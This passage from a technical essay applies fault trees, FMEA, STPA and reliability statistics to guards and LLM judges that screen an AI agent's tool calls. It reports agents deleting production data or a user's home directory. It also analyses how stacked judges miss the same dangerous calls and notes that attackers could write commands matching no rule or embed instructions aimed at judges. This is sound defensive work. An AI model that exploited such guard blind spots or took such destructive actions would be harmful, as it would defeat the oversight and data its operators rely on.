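| Reverse | The condition selects new orders, not old ones | Block the call if any matching order is recent |
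| Part of | The orders go but their invoices stay | Require both deletions together |
| As well as | Linked customer records go too | Count the rows in every affected table |
| Other than | The call names a different table | Allow only the orders table |

The FMEA of the order-archiving job had rows for a late cutoff and a wrong table, but none for a reversed condition or orphaned invoices. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) calls incorrect arguments the most common failure when an agent carries out an otherwise reasonable plan, though Naik and colleagues found that missing calls were more frequent for most models in their tests. The lists grow quickly, since ten tools with three arguments each and six guide words give 180 deviations. Guide words also help little with free text, because it is unclear what "more" of a shell command would be.

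ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned but the design is inadequate for the situation, or when people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. A camera may meet its specification and still fail to show a pedestrian in front of a low sun. Similarly, a judge may perform as well as it did in testing and still misread a script with comments in Thai. Engineers following the standard sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then test to shrink the hazardous groups. For a guard, that means collecting unfamiliar commands from logs and adding them to its tests. The size of the unknown group remains a matter of judgement, and a general-purpose agent's situations can't be limited in the way a car can be limited to a defined set of roads.

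### Simplex and the safe fallback

In a Simplex architecture, a simple controller that engineers have verified can overrule a complex one that they cannot verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for vehicles and robots. A learned controller runs the machine, and a switch transfers control to the simple controller when a monitor detects danger. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) mentions a variant, Black-Box Simplex, for controllers whose internals are unavailable, which would suit a language model. An ordinary action guard has a monitor and can block a call, but it has no second controller to continue the task.

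The design depends on a known fallback because the monitor has to switch while the fallback can still succeed, and engineers can't work out when that is without knowing what the fallback is. Suppose the fallback is to brake. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so the monitor must switch at least 40 metres from the obstacle.

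Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply the same reasoning to language-model agents. They define the safety value of a state z as

V(z) = max over π of [min over t of ℓ(sₜ)]

Here ℓ is the distance from failure at each moment t, negative once failure has occurred, and π is any policy that could take over from state z. V is therefore the smallest distance from failure reached under the best such policy. If V is negative, no policy can prevent failure from state z.

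In one of their tests, an agent had to bring a shopping cart from $469.89 to below $50 by removing at most five of seven items. An unguarded Llama model first removed items costing $68.50 and $23.95. At that point, removing the right three items would still have brought the total to $31.46. It then removed an item costing $14.47, and the lowest total it could reach became $50.99. The agent was now certain to fail, even though it had two removals left.

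In simulated driving tests, a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a collision hardly improved the success rate, even with a recovery policy attached, because it often detected danger too late for recovery. Training the monitor and the recovery policy together worked better, but it required a simulator that reliably showed the outcome of each action, and few agents work in settings that have one.

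Stopping is usually safe before an irreversible call. For a shopping agent, refusing to pay is a good fallback. Misra and colleagues count "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions for an industrial adviser with poor evidence or too little authority. Halfway through a task, however, stopping can do damage. Carlucci and colleagues list a scenario in which a stop interrupts an operation between its destructive and constructive phases. For example, if an agent has deleted a shop's old price list and not yet loaded the new one, stopping leaves the shop with no prices.

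The safe state therefore has to be part of the task's design, and what it is depends on the tools:

- In a database, the agent can work inside a transaction, in which either every step takes effect or none does. The fallback is to undo the transaction.
- Where no transaction is available, the harness can require the constructive step first. If the agent loads and checks the new price list before deleting the old one, a stop at any point leaves a complete list.
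- Nobody can recall an email or a payment that has gone out. The fallback is to stop sending and give a person a record of what has gone. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends idempotency tokens, which let a tool recognise a repeated call and carry it out only once, so that whoever resumes the task does not pay twice.

Yu and colleagues consider adapting Simplex to language models an open question, because the models' failures come from faulty reasoning rather than from hardware. That seems right for open-ended tasks, where no simple program could finish the work. But a script that undoes a transaction is simple enough to verify.

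### The lost database, analysed again

An STPA of the coding agent can start from the fault tree's top event, the permanent loss of production data. The analyst then lists everything that gives commands affecting the data, including the guard, the staff and the backup system:

| Command | Not given | Given wrongly | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent changes data | Expired records stay | Overwrites correct records | Deletes before a backup finishes | An import stops halfway |
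| Guard blocks a call | A destructive call runs | Blocks the reload that follows a deletion | The verdict comes after the call has run | Holds a reload overnight |
| Backup system removes old copies | Storage fills and new backups stop | Removes the only good copy | Removes good copies before anyone notices an error | Not applicable |
| Staff stop the agent | A deletion continues | Stop it between deletion and reload | Stop it after the damage | Not applicable |

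Two of these entries lead to losses that are not in the fault tree. Suppose the agent overwrites customers' addresses with wrong ones, staff notice after 40 days, and the backup system keeps copies for 30. By then, every remaining copy restores correctly but contains the wrong addresses. The tree includes copies that the agent deleted and copies that would not restore, but not copies that restore with wrong data. The remedy is to keep some copies for longer than an error is likely to go unnoticed.

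The guard causes the other loss by blocking a call. Suppose the agent rebuilds a table by moving its rows to a temporary one, deleting the original and reloading the rows. The judge times out on the reload, and the guard, which rightly fails closed, holds the call for a person. Overnight, a routine job clears temporary tables, and any rows newer than the last backup are lost. In the fault tree, blocking a call could only reduce the risk of a loss. The constraint is that the guard must either approve the whole sequence before the first destructive step or require the agent to run it as a transaction.

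The control structure also has a place for an incident that the tree would have left under "other". In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), an interviewee described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents. The sub-agents ran out of room for their instructions, lost them and deleted the user's home directory. An analyst who draws a line from the agent to each sub-agent has a reason to ask what happens if an instruction does not get through.

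The fault tree gives information that the STPA table lacks. An STPA would probably also reveal that the agent's credential can delete backups, but not that withdrawing this permission removes half of the minimal cut sets, or that every route in the tree takes at least three faults. The tree's AND gate also makes the analyst ask whether the two layers of the guard fail independently. With even rough probabilities, the tree can show which weakness to fix first, whereas the STPA table gives equal prominence to full storage and the loss of the only good copy. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately left their findings unranked because they had no frequency data. An operator with 5,138 candidate requirements would need some way to choose among them.

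| | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One unwanted event | Each part or function | Losses, and a diagram of who commands what |
| The analyst looks for | Combinations of events that cause it | Ways in which each part can fail | Commands that are unsafe in some circumstances |
| Harm with no failed part | Included if the analyst thinks of it | Easily missed | A main purpose of the method |
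| Basis for setting priorities | Cut sets, and probabilities if available | Scores for each row | The losses at stake, with no likelihoods |

A careful analyst could have put both of the missing losses in the tree from the start, though nothing in the procedure would have prompted it. Once STPA has found them, the tree can take them in. Good copies that expire before anyone notices the error become a new event, E, beside the deleted copies (D) and the copies that will not restore (U):

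T = (M + W + I + O)(RJ + B)(D + U + E)

The tree now has 24 minimal cut sets, and withdrawing the permission to delete backups removes a third of them instead of half. The blocked reload needs a separate branch, joined to the rest by an OR gate directly under the top event, because every product in this formula requires the guard to let a call through.

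## How complete and repeatable the analyses are

The STPA of the coding agent revealed two ways of losing data that the fault tree had missed, and another analyst might well find a third. Gaps like these carry over to the guard because its rules come from the analysis. Repeatability is whether a second team would produce the same list of what can go wrong, and completeness is how much of what can go wrong is on the list. Researchers can test repeatability by having two teams do the same analysis. Completeness is much harder to test because nobody has the full list to compare with.

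### Two hospital teams, one process

Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, had two teams from one London hospital trust carry out the same FMEA in parallel. They analysed the prescribing, giving and monitoring of vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that can damage the kidneys if the dose is wrong. Both teams included senior doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and had the same leader, facilitator and ground rules.

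The two teams mapped the process in much the same way, and each listed 50 failures, but only 17 failures were on both lists. That is 20% of the 83 distinct failures. Shebl's figure is 17% because it counts each shared failure twice in the total.

The two teams' priorities differed even more, and no failure appeared on both top-five lists. The first team's risk priority numbers (RPNs) ranged from 12 to 168, and the second team's from 32 to 576. A hospital that acted on every failure with an RPN of at least 168 would have addressed three of the first team's failures or 34 of the second's. The teams proposed 26 and 39 remedies, which are the closest hospital equivalent to guard rules. They had nine remedies in common, some as general as training staff.

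Shebl suspects that the teams' membership partly explains this. The first team, which had a laboratory manager, treated laboratory analysis as a separate step, while the second, which had four pharmacists, included two pharmacy reviews. A database administrator and a security engineer would probably fill in a guard's FMEA differently too. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that scores also differed considerably between members of the same team, and that the procedure for combining them could change which failures ranked first.

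This comparison shows that two competent teams can follow the same procedure and finish with quite different lists. It covered only one pair of teams, so 20% is not a general rate of agreement.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then compared the lists with three years of the hospitals' incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route. Omitted doses were the most common incident in the reports, yet neither team had listed them. The teams could have agreed on every row and still had this gap. Naik and colleagues found that agents often omit calls too, so an analyst has good reason to check for omissions separately.

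Incident reports are an incomplete check because they contain only what staff noticed and chose to report. A new agent has no reports yet.

### FMEA, fault trees and STPA on the same systems

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group listed software safety requirements for a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system, using STPA for one system, FMEA for another and fault trees for the third. They measured recall, which they defined as the number of requirements found with one method divided by the total found with all three. Average recall was 0.443 for STPA, 0.326 for FMEA and 0.231 for fault trees.

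These three figures add up to exactly 1. Either no two methods found the same requirement, or the total counted shared requirements more than once. The second explanation seems more likely. If it is right, the experiment compared the lengths of the lists and is weak evidence about completeness. In that case, STPA's lists were about a third longer than FMEA's and nearly twice as long as those from fault trees. STPA also took longer, at 116 minutes on average against 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees, so it found only about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA. Each average comes from three group reports by students with little experience of safety analysis.

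*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) includes the matched lists, which makes its comparison easier to interpret. It applies both methods to a car system that warns the driver of a collision and then brakes. The FMEA identified 21 hazards and the STPA 22. The paper reports 13 hazards in common, but two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each, so the 13 correspond to 11 on the STPA list. That leaves 8 hazards that only the FMEA identified and 11 that only the STPA identified. With the shared hazards counted as 11, the total is 30.

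The STPA gave more detailed causes, particularly for communication errors, but the FMEA did about as well on software errors, which critics consider FMEA's weak point. A different person did each analysis, and the two had different backgrounds, so the differences in results may come from the analysts. Neither analysis listed a human error, although the system's first action is to warn a driver, who may ignore or misunderstand the warning. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves too little human input for such errors to appear.

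An operator who uses a second method will find hazards that the first missed, whichever comes first, but a company may not be willing to pay for it. Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, interviewed 30 industry practitioners about how they manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and asked for their first reactions to FMEA and STPA. The interviews suggested that both methods could add missing structure to this work but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. First reactions help show whether people might adopt a method, but they are not evidence that it finds the right hazards. In interviews that Shebl analysed, hospital staff who had used FMEA said it was useful for identifying failures but very subjective.

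FMEA is also slow. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, quotes an estimate by Franklin, Shebl and Barber that a typical hospital FMEA takes 96 staff hours, with eight people attending eight 90-minute meetings.

### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between two independent lists gives a rough estimate of how many failures are on neither. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch has marks.

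Suppose that a process has N possible failures. One team finds n₁ of them, another finds n₂, and m are on both lists. If the teams work independently and every failure is equally easy to find, the second team should find about the same share of the first team's list as of the whole:

m / n₁ = n₂ / N, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m

For the hospital teams, N = 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147. They found 83 between them, so about 64 remain unfound. On this estimate, each team found about a third of the failures and the two together found 56%. The incident reports happen to give a similar figure, since 13 of the 22 incidents (59%) were of a listed type, but that is a share of incidents, not of failure types. The estimate is imprecise because the teams had only 17 failures in common, and a 95% interval for the total runs from roughly 100 to 185.

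The formula assumes that both teams analysed the same system and divided its failures equally finely. It also depends on matching their findings correctly. For the car system, if hazards are counted using the broader STPA categories, the FMEA has 19, the STPA has 22 and they share 11. This gives an estimate of 38 hazards, 8 of them found by neither analysis. The published counts of 21, 22 and 13 give about 36, with 6 found by neither.

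The assumption of equal ease does the most damage when it is wrong, and it usually is wrong. Imagine 100 failures, half of them obvious and half obscure. Each team finds 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones:

- Each team's list: 40 + 5 = 45
- Expected overlap: 32 + 0.5 = 32.5
- Estimated total: 45 × 45 / 32.5 ≈ 62
- Failures found by at least one team: 57.5

The formula gives an estimate of about five remaining failures, but the true number is more than 42. The omitted doses may have been obscure in this sense, since both teams overlooked them. The estimate can also be too high when two teams have different specialities, because each may find what the other misses, leaving little overlap.

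An operator can still use the method as a warning that an analysis is incomplete. If two engineers separately list the ways an agent could misuse its database tool and their lists barely overlap, they should look for more before anyone writes the guard's rules. Near-total overlap may only mean that both engineers thought of the same obvious things.

### Language models as analysts

A language model can draft a second list in minutes, while a human team can need 96 hours. Evidence on the quality of these drafts is mixed, and much of it concerns older models. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects several earlier results. In one study, 64% of a model's responses in a hazard analysis contained useful information. In another, the share of valid scenarios that four models produced for HAZOP was between 0.19 and 0.37. In a third, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control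 actions that ChatGPT wrote for an STPA. The 64% figure doesn't measure completeness, because a response can count as useful if it contains one good hazard and omits ten others.

In *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, Clegg, Habli and McDermid (University of York, 2024) had GPT-4 draw fault trees for four short system descriptions, 15 to 20 times each. GPT-4 identified how parts fail but often combined the failures incorrectly. In one description, two air-conditioning packs both had to work to maintain the cabin air. Either failure is then enough to cause trouble, so the two belong under an OR gate, but GPT-4 put them under an AND gate. If each pack fails once in 100 flights, that mistake makes the calculated risk about 200 times too low. GPT-4 also never included the emergency brakes in its tree for an aircraft's braking system until someone prompted it.

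An analyst typically needed five to ten attempts to correct a tree, and the errors could change from one run to the next. Most users in the research group still preferred correcting a tree to drawing one by hand. Clegg and colleagues found that corrections went well if the user already understood the system, which is less likely for a new design.

Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, report better results for FMEA. They gave general-purpose models architecture diagrams of car systems and compared the output with expert-approved answers. The models were 92% accurate at extracting signals and categorising components, and 70–90% accurate at scoring severity, occurrence and detection. They could not reliably devise new ways to detect a failure, and poor diagrams made their output much worse. The scoring figures measure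 agreement with one set of experts, and experts can differ widely in their scores, as the two hospital teams did.

*JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can use a fault tree it is given. The benchmark has 126 trees with an average of 140 nodes. The model must find every underlying fault by questioning a simulated user, who answers vaguely and later corrects an earlier statement. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, solving 53.76% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 41.40%. Newer models would probably do better. Human experts drew three of the trees. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the rest, which experts then reviewed. The scores measure diagnosis with a given tree, not whether the tree is complete, because a fault missing from the tree could not lower them.

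Fault trees generated by models are hard to score because two trees can look different but have the same logic. In *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition*, Kim, Souza and colleagues (2026) propose comparing the generated tree's minimal cut sets with those of an expert's reference tree. Precision is the share of generated cut sets that are in the reference, and recall is the share of reference cut sets that the model reproduced. They have not yet reported results, but the coding agent's tree shows how the measure would work.

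The original tree for lost production data has 16 minimal cut sets. Suppose a model draws it correctly except that it joins the two layers of the guard with an OR gate, so that a miss by either one lets a call through. Its tree has 24 cut sets, and only the eight involving a bypass are also in the original. Precision is 8/24, or 33%, and recall is 8/16, or 50%, so a single wrong gate clearly lowers both scores. Now suppose the model draws everything correctly and also includes the case where the good copies expire before anyone notices an error. This tree also has 24 cut sets. Its recall is 100%, but its precision is 67%, because the eight new cut sets count as mistakes even though they fill a real gap in the expert's tree.

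The order in which people and models work may matter as much as the model's skill. Siddique argues that engineers who start from an AI's list tend to think within its categories, spend most of their time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard they think of that isn't on it. He expects these effects to multiply. For example, suppose an engineer working alone finds 60% of the hazards and a model finds 50%. If they work independently, together they find 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. If the engineer reads the model's list first, and each of the three effects cuts the engineer's chance of finding a hazard the model missed by 30%, that chance falls from 60% to about 21%. Together they then find about 60%, the same as the engineer alone.

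Those percentages are invented, and Siddique offers a theory with no new measurements. But his advice is easy to follow. The engineer can write a list before looking at the model's, which also keeps the two lists independent enough to compare.

### An STPA of the AI analyst

If a language model helps to write the guard's rules, its mistakes are hazards too. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built an AI tool that performs STPA, then applied STPA to tools of this kind, an approach they call meta-STPA. The controllers in their diagram are the language model, the program that checks its output, a voting system that compares several models, a gate on the export of reports, and the engineer on call. Each can give unsafe commands. For example, the tool might email a report while errors remain unresolved, or a tampered system description might steer the analysis.

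The researchers used such hazards to derive eight rules for running the tool, all enforced in code. These include logging every model call, recording the exact model version, and blocking the distribution of reports with unresolved errors. Another 21 principles, such as not inventing safety standards, guide how the model writes the analysis. Adding these principles to the prompt raised the tool's average safety score on a set of adversarial tests from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not raise the score.

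The tool also makes the model examine every command in the control structure. For each command, it creates a slot for each of STPA's four kinds of unsafe action, and the model must either fill the slot or explain why it does not apply. However, a command missing from the control structure gets no slots. In the archive example, if nobody had included the scheduled job that deletes old files, the model could have filled every slot and still missed the loss.

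When the researchers had the tool analyse its own design, two Claude models together recovered all eight rules and 18 of the 21 principles. A weaker pair recovered three rules and 12 principles. Like any comparison with an answer key, this shows only that the stronger models could find what the researchers had already listed. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an exploratory run suggested coverage of the eight rules had jumped to 100%. The jump disappeared when they repeated the test with fixed settings, and the version with no principles in its prompt mentioned the most hazards of this kind.

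Their voting system also had the matching problem. At first it compared only identifiers, so it reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. A later version compared words, but it still found far fewer matches than a method that compared meanings, with a gap of 43 to 61 percentage points for most kinds of entry. Missing that many matches would greatly inflate an estimate of unfound failures. If two lists of 50 failures share 30, the formula gives an estimated total of about 83, but if the software finds only five of those matches, the estimate rises to 500.

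## Experiments on whether stacked guards fail independently

A fault tree can contain every relevant event and still give the wrong probability if some of the events tend to happen together. In the tree for lost production data, the rule layer and the judge each miss 10% of destructive calls, and multiplying these rates gives 1% of calls getting past both. That is correct only if the judge also misses 10% of the calls that the rule layer has missed.

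The assumption that guards fail independently matters more as the stack grows. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time, the same rate as one technique alone. Only experiments can show where real guards fall between these extremes.

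### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The classic experiment tested N-version programming, a method for ordinary software in which several people write programs from the same specification without consulting each other. The system runs the programs side by side and acts on the majority's answer. A Swedish railway system used a stricter variant with two programs and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. Stacked guards resemble this variant because any one of them can block a call. All three designs rely on their components not making the same mistake on the same input.

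In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simplified missile defence problem, deciding from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

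Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would have predicted about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students made the same mistakes separately, and the shared failures involved programs from both universities rather than from one group of classmates. One task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

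Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody. When they asked the students which parts caused the most trouble, the answers were "surprisingly similar". Another possibility is that testing removes the one-off mistakes and leaves the common ones.

The result was controversial enough that Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, but a recent repetition had a similar result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entry tests. Across a million further tests, these programs had 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 predicted if they failed independently. Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to difficult or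 ambiguous passages in the specification, whereas in 1986 Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame.

Redundancy still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times, while a majority vote of three programs failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. Layers that tend to fail together can therefore be worth having, but multiplying their failure rates greatly overstates the benefit.

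### How hard cases cause joint misses

Two guards that share no code, training data or supplier can still miss the same calls. Suppose a fifth of dangerous calls are hard to recognise, and each guard misses half of the hard ones and none of the others. Each guard then misses 10% of dangerous calls. Even if their verdicts on the hard calls are independent, both miss a quarter of those calls, or 5% of all dangerous calls. Multiplying the two overall miss rates would give only 1%.

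More generally, let θ be the chance that a guard misses a particular call, and let p be the average of θ over all dangerous calls. If two guards find the same calls equally hard and are otherwise independent, then

P(both miss) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

In the example, this is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The variance is zero only if every call is equally hard, so in practice the joint miss rate of two such guards is above p². Eckhardt and Lee established this for software in 1985.

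If different calls are hard for the two guards, the covariance of the guards' θ values replaces the variance. This covariance can be close to zero, or negative if calls that are hard for one guard tend to be easy for the other. That is the argument for combining different kinds of guards, such as a rule layer and a judge.

### Rules and judges on the same 560 actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) tested the argument on action guards. The test set has 1,119 proposed actions, each labeled with the correct response: 560 to block, 379 to allow and 180 to warn about. The rule layer consists of 174 text patterns. The four judges are GPT-5.5 and three Claude models that Yang requested as Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The judges did not see the human-written descriptions of the actions, which often revealed the danger.

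If a referral to a person counts as a catch, the rule layer missed 75 of the 560 dangerous actions (13.4%). Haiku and Opus missed 59 each (10.5%) and Sonnet missed 95 (17.0%). The joint misses were as follows:

| Pair | Predicted if independent | Both missed | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 6 (1.1%) | 29 (5.2%) | 1.32 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10 (1.8%) | 49 (8.8%) | 1.21 |
| Rule layer and Haiku | 8 (1.4%) | 9 (1.6%) | 1.94 |
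| Rule layer and Opus | 8 (1.4%) | 7 (1.3%) | 2.06 |
| Rule layer and Sonnet | 13 (2.3%) | 10 (1.8%) | 2.13 |

When Haiku missed a dangerous action, Opus also missed it about half the time. Misses were significantly correlated in all six pairs of judges, but in none of the four pairs that combined the rule layer with a judge.

The last column gives what Yang calls multiplication-equivalent layers. If n independent layers each missed a share g of dangerous actions, together they would miss gⁿ. Yang takes g as the geometric mean of the real layers' miss rates and works out which n would give the observed joint miss rate J:

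n = ln J / ln g

For Haiku and Opus, the effective number of independent layers is n = ln(29/560) / ln(59/560) = 1.32, so the second judge adds about a third of a layer. When referrals are counted as misses, all four judges together are equivalent to only 1.65 independent layers.

Using different suppliers made little difference. Yang later added a judge from DeepSeek, and pairing it with each of the other judges gave between 1.26 and 1.34 layers on that stricter count.

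A guard's own miss rate is also a poor guide to how much it adds to a stack. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals as misses), but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had all missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions on its own, yet it caught a few that such a group had missed. Operators choosing a new layer should therefore test it on the calls that the existing layers miss.

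### Unfamiliar cases, referrals and changing models

A layer can fail independently and still be of little use. The rule layer missed 52.9% of 87 dangerous actions from areas the rules did not target, such as cloud identity and software supply chains. It missed about 6% of the rest, but that figure understates how often the layer misses unfamiliar actions, because the developers had used some of those cases to tune the rules and had added rules after seeing failures on others. In an unfamiliar area, a rule layer like this one lets through about half of the dangerous actions that the judge misses.

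The near-independence may not hold on other test sets either. Every layer missed most of the 558 dangerous shell scripts in a set from another research team. The rule layer's misses were only about halfway between complete overlap with a judge's misses and independence from them, and two judges' misses overlapped more. Much of the overlap between the rule layer and the judges arose because some scripts were harder for every layer.

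Yang found that the choice of whether to count a referral to a person as a catch reversed five conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that referred most. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, so its miss rate is 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they do not. It seemed to catch 21 actions that all three Claude judges had missed, but 8 of those were only referrals. Whether a referral should count depends on what the person does next, which Yang did not test.

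The guard's FMEA table lists a silent change of judge model, and this failure occurred during the experiment. Yang requested Opus 5, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was the field recording which model had answered each call. The substitutions affected 79% of the dangerous actions in the unfamiliar areas but only 32% of those in the set used to tune the rules. Yang had planned to analyse only the verdicts from the version that answered most batches, but dropped the plan because it would have left only 279 of the 560 dangerous actions.

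When Yang repeated the test with fixed model versions, the miss rates changed considerably. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 dangerous actions and Sonnet 5 missed 95, but Sonnet 4.6 blocked far more harmless ones. The judges' misses still overlapped, and the rule layer still failed almost independently of the judges.

Even so, Yang does not claim to have established independence. Seven joint misses are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The 95% interval for the rule layer with Opus runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%, and the upper end is nearly twice the prediction. Yang had decided in advance that the odds of one layer missing an action should change by no more than a factor of two when the other layer misses it. The data could not confirm this for any of the four pairs. Yang rejected a looser limit that all four pairs met, because two judges whose misses plainly overlapped also met it.

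Larger tests would help only up to a point. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. Even to show with 95% confidence that a stack of guards misses fewer than one dangerous call in 10,000, an operator would need about 30,000 dangerous test calls with no joint misses.

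### Attackers and mixed panels

Yang's experiment did not include attackers who adapted to the guards. Someone who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them, leaving only the judges to stop it. The same command can also contain arguments or instructions aimed at the judges. The experiment therefore showed the rule layer's near-independence only for ordinary dangerous actions, and it may not hold for deliberate attacks.

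Alotaibi and Ahmed's *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026) did include attackers who adapted. It examined layered defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not show that any pair of safeguards was diverse. Harmful requests that got past one safeguard tended to get past another, and this overlap was about as strong as the agreement between two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to push through than others, as in the software experiments.

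They also warn that testing safeguards one at a time does not show what an attacker can do to the whole stack. An operator who expects attacks therefore has to test the whole stack by attacking it.

The evidence is more encouraging for judges with different roles. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), language models reviewed proposed changes to cloud systems, such as deleting old backups or opening a firewall. An agent that checked its own proposal approved 18.5% of unsafe changes. A panel running on one model was no better, at 21.0%. Another panel used different models in different roles, such as security auditor and database administrator, and let certain roles veto a change. That panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes.

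The roles seem to have mattered as well as the models. With generic instructions in place of the roles, the panel approved 14.8%. Yang gave every judge the same instructions, which may partly explain why changing supplier helped so little there. But He and Yu built the panel themselves and tested it on synthetic scenarios from templates. Some of these scenarios involved the dangers that a backup or security reviewer would look for, so the 0.3% is unlikely to hold for dangers that no reviewer's role covers.

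### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have a standard way of including common-cause failures in a calculation. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that have a cause that also disables its partner. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, split a component's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ. For two guards with the same miss rate p, the corresponding formula is approximately

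P(both miss) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

This reduces to p² if β is 0 and to p if β is 1. For Haiku and Opus, p is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052, which gives a β of about 0.46. Nearly all the joint misses come from the shared part, which contributes 0.048, while the independent part contributes 0.003.

Industrial hardware does considerably better. Hauge and colleagues, working mainly at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. They recommend the following values, all higher than those in the 2013 edition of the industry's data handbook:

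| Equipment | β in the 2013 handbook | β after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure relief valves | 5% | 11% |
| Shutdown valves | 5% | 12% |
| Gas detectors | 7% | 15% |
| Fire dampers | 5% | 20% |

The next edition of the handbook, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), updated its beta factors based on this review. Even engineers with decades of experience had been assuming too much independence. The two judges' beta factor is two to four times the revised values.

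The best estimate of β for the rule layer with Opus is zero, but the upper end of the 95% interval is about 0.12, the same as the β for shutdown valves. An operator without local data could reasonably use about 0.12 for a rule layer and a judge, and about 0.5 for two judges with the same instructions. These values apply only to ordinary dangerous calls, because an attacker can choose calls that both layers miss.

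Hauge and colleagues distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, which exposes several components to that cause. For example, the root cause may be sand in a pipe, and the coupling factor is that two similar valves sit in that pipe. For two judges, the root cause might be a deletion disguised as routine maintenance, and the coupling factor might be similar training or identical instructions. Giving the judges different information, such as the user's request to one and the resolved command to the other, might weaken the coupling, but Yang did not test that.

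Engineers should model a shared part separately, rather than through β, when they can name it. At one Norwegian facility, several shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. They all drew power from the same hydraulic unit, and a recent overhaul had probably left air in its lines. Hauge and colleagues would ideally model such a unit separately. The worked tree does this for the harness with event B, the bypass.

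### When a layer earns credit

Layers of protection analysis (LOPA), a method from the process industries, has a stricter way of dealing with dependence. The analyst estimates how often something starts an accident sequence, then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each protection fails when needed. A protection earns credit in this multiplication only if it meets several conditions:

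- It can stop the sequence by itself.
- It does not depend on whatever started the sequence, or on another protection that already has credit.
- Engineers can test it and audit the results.

Analysts usually require a barrier to stop at least nine sequences in ten. According to Hauge and colleagues, Norwegian petroleum regulations require "sufficient independence" between barriers where more than one is necessary.

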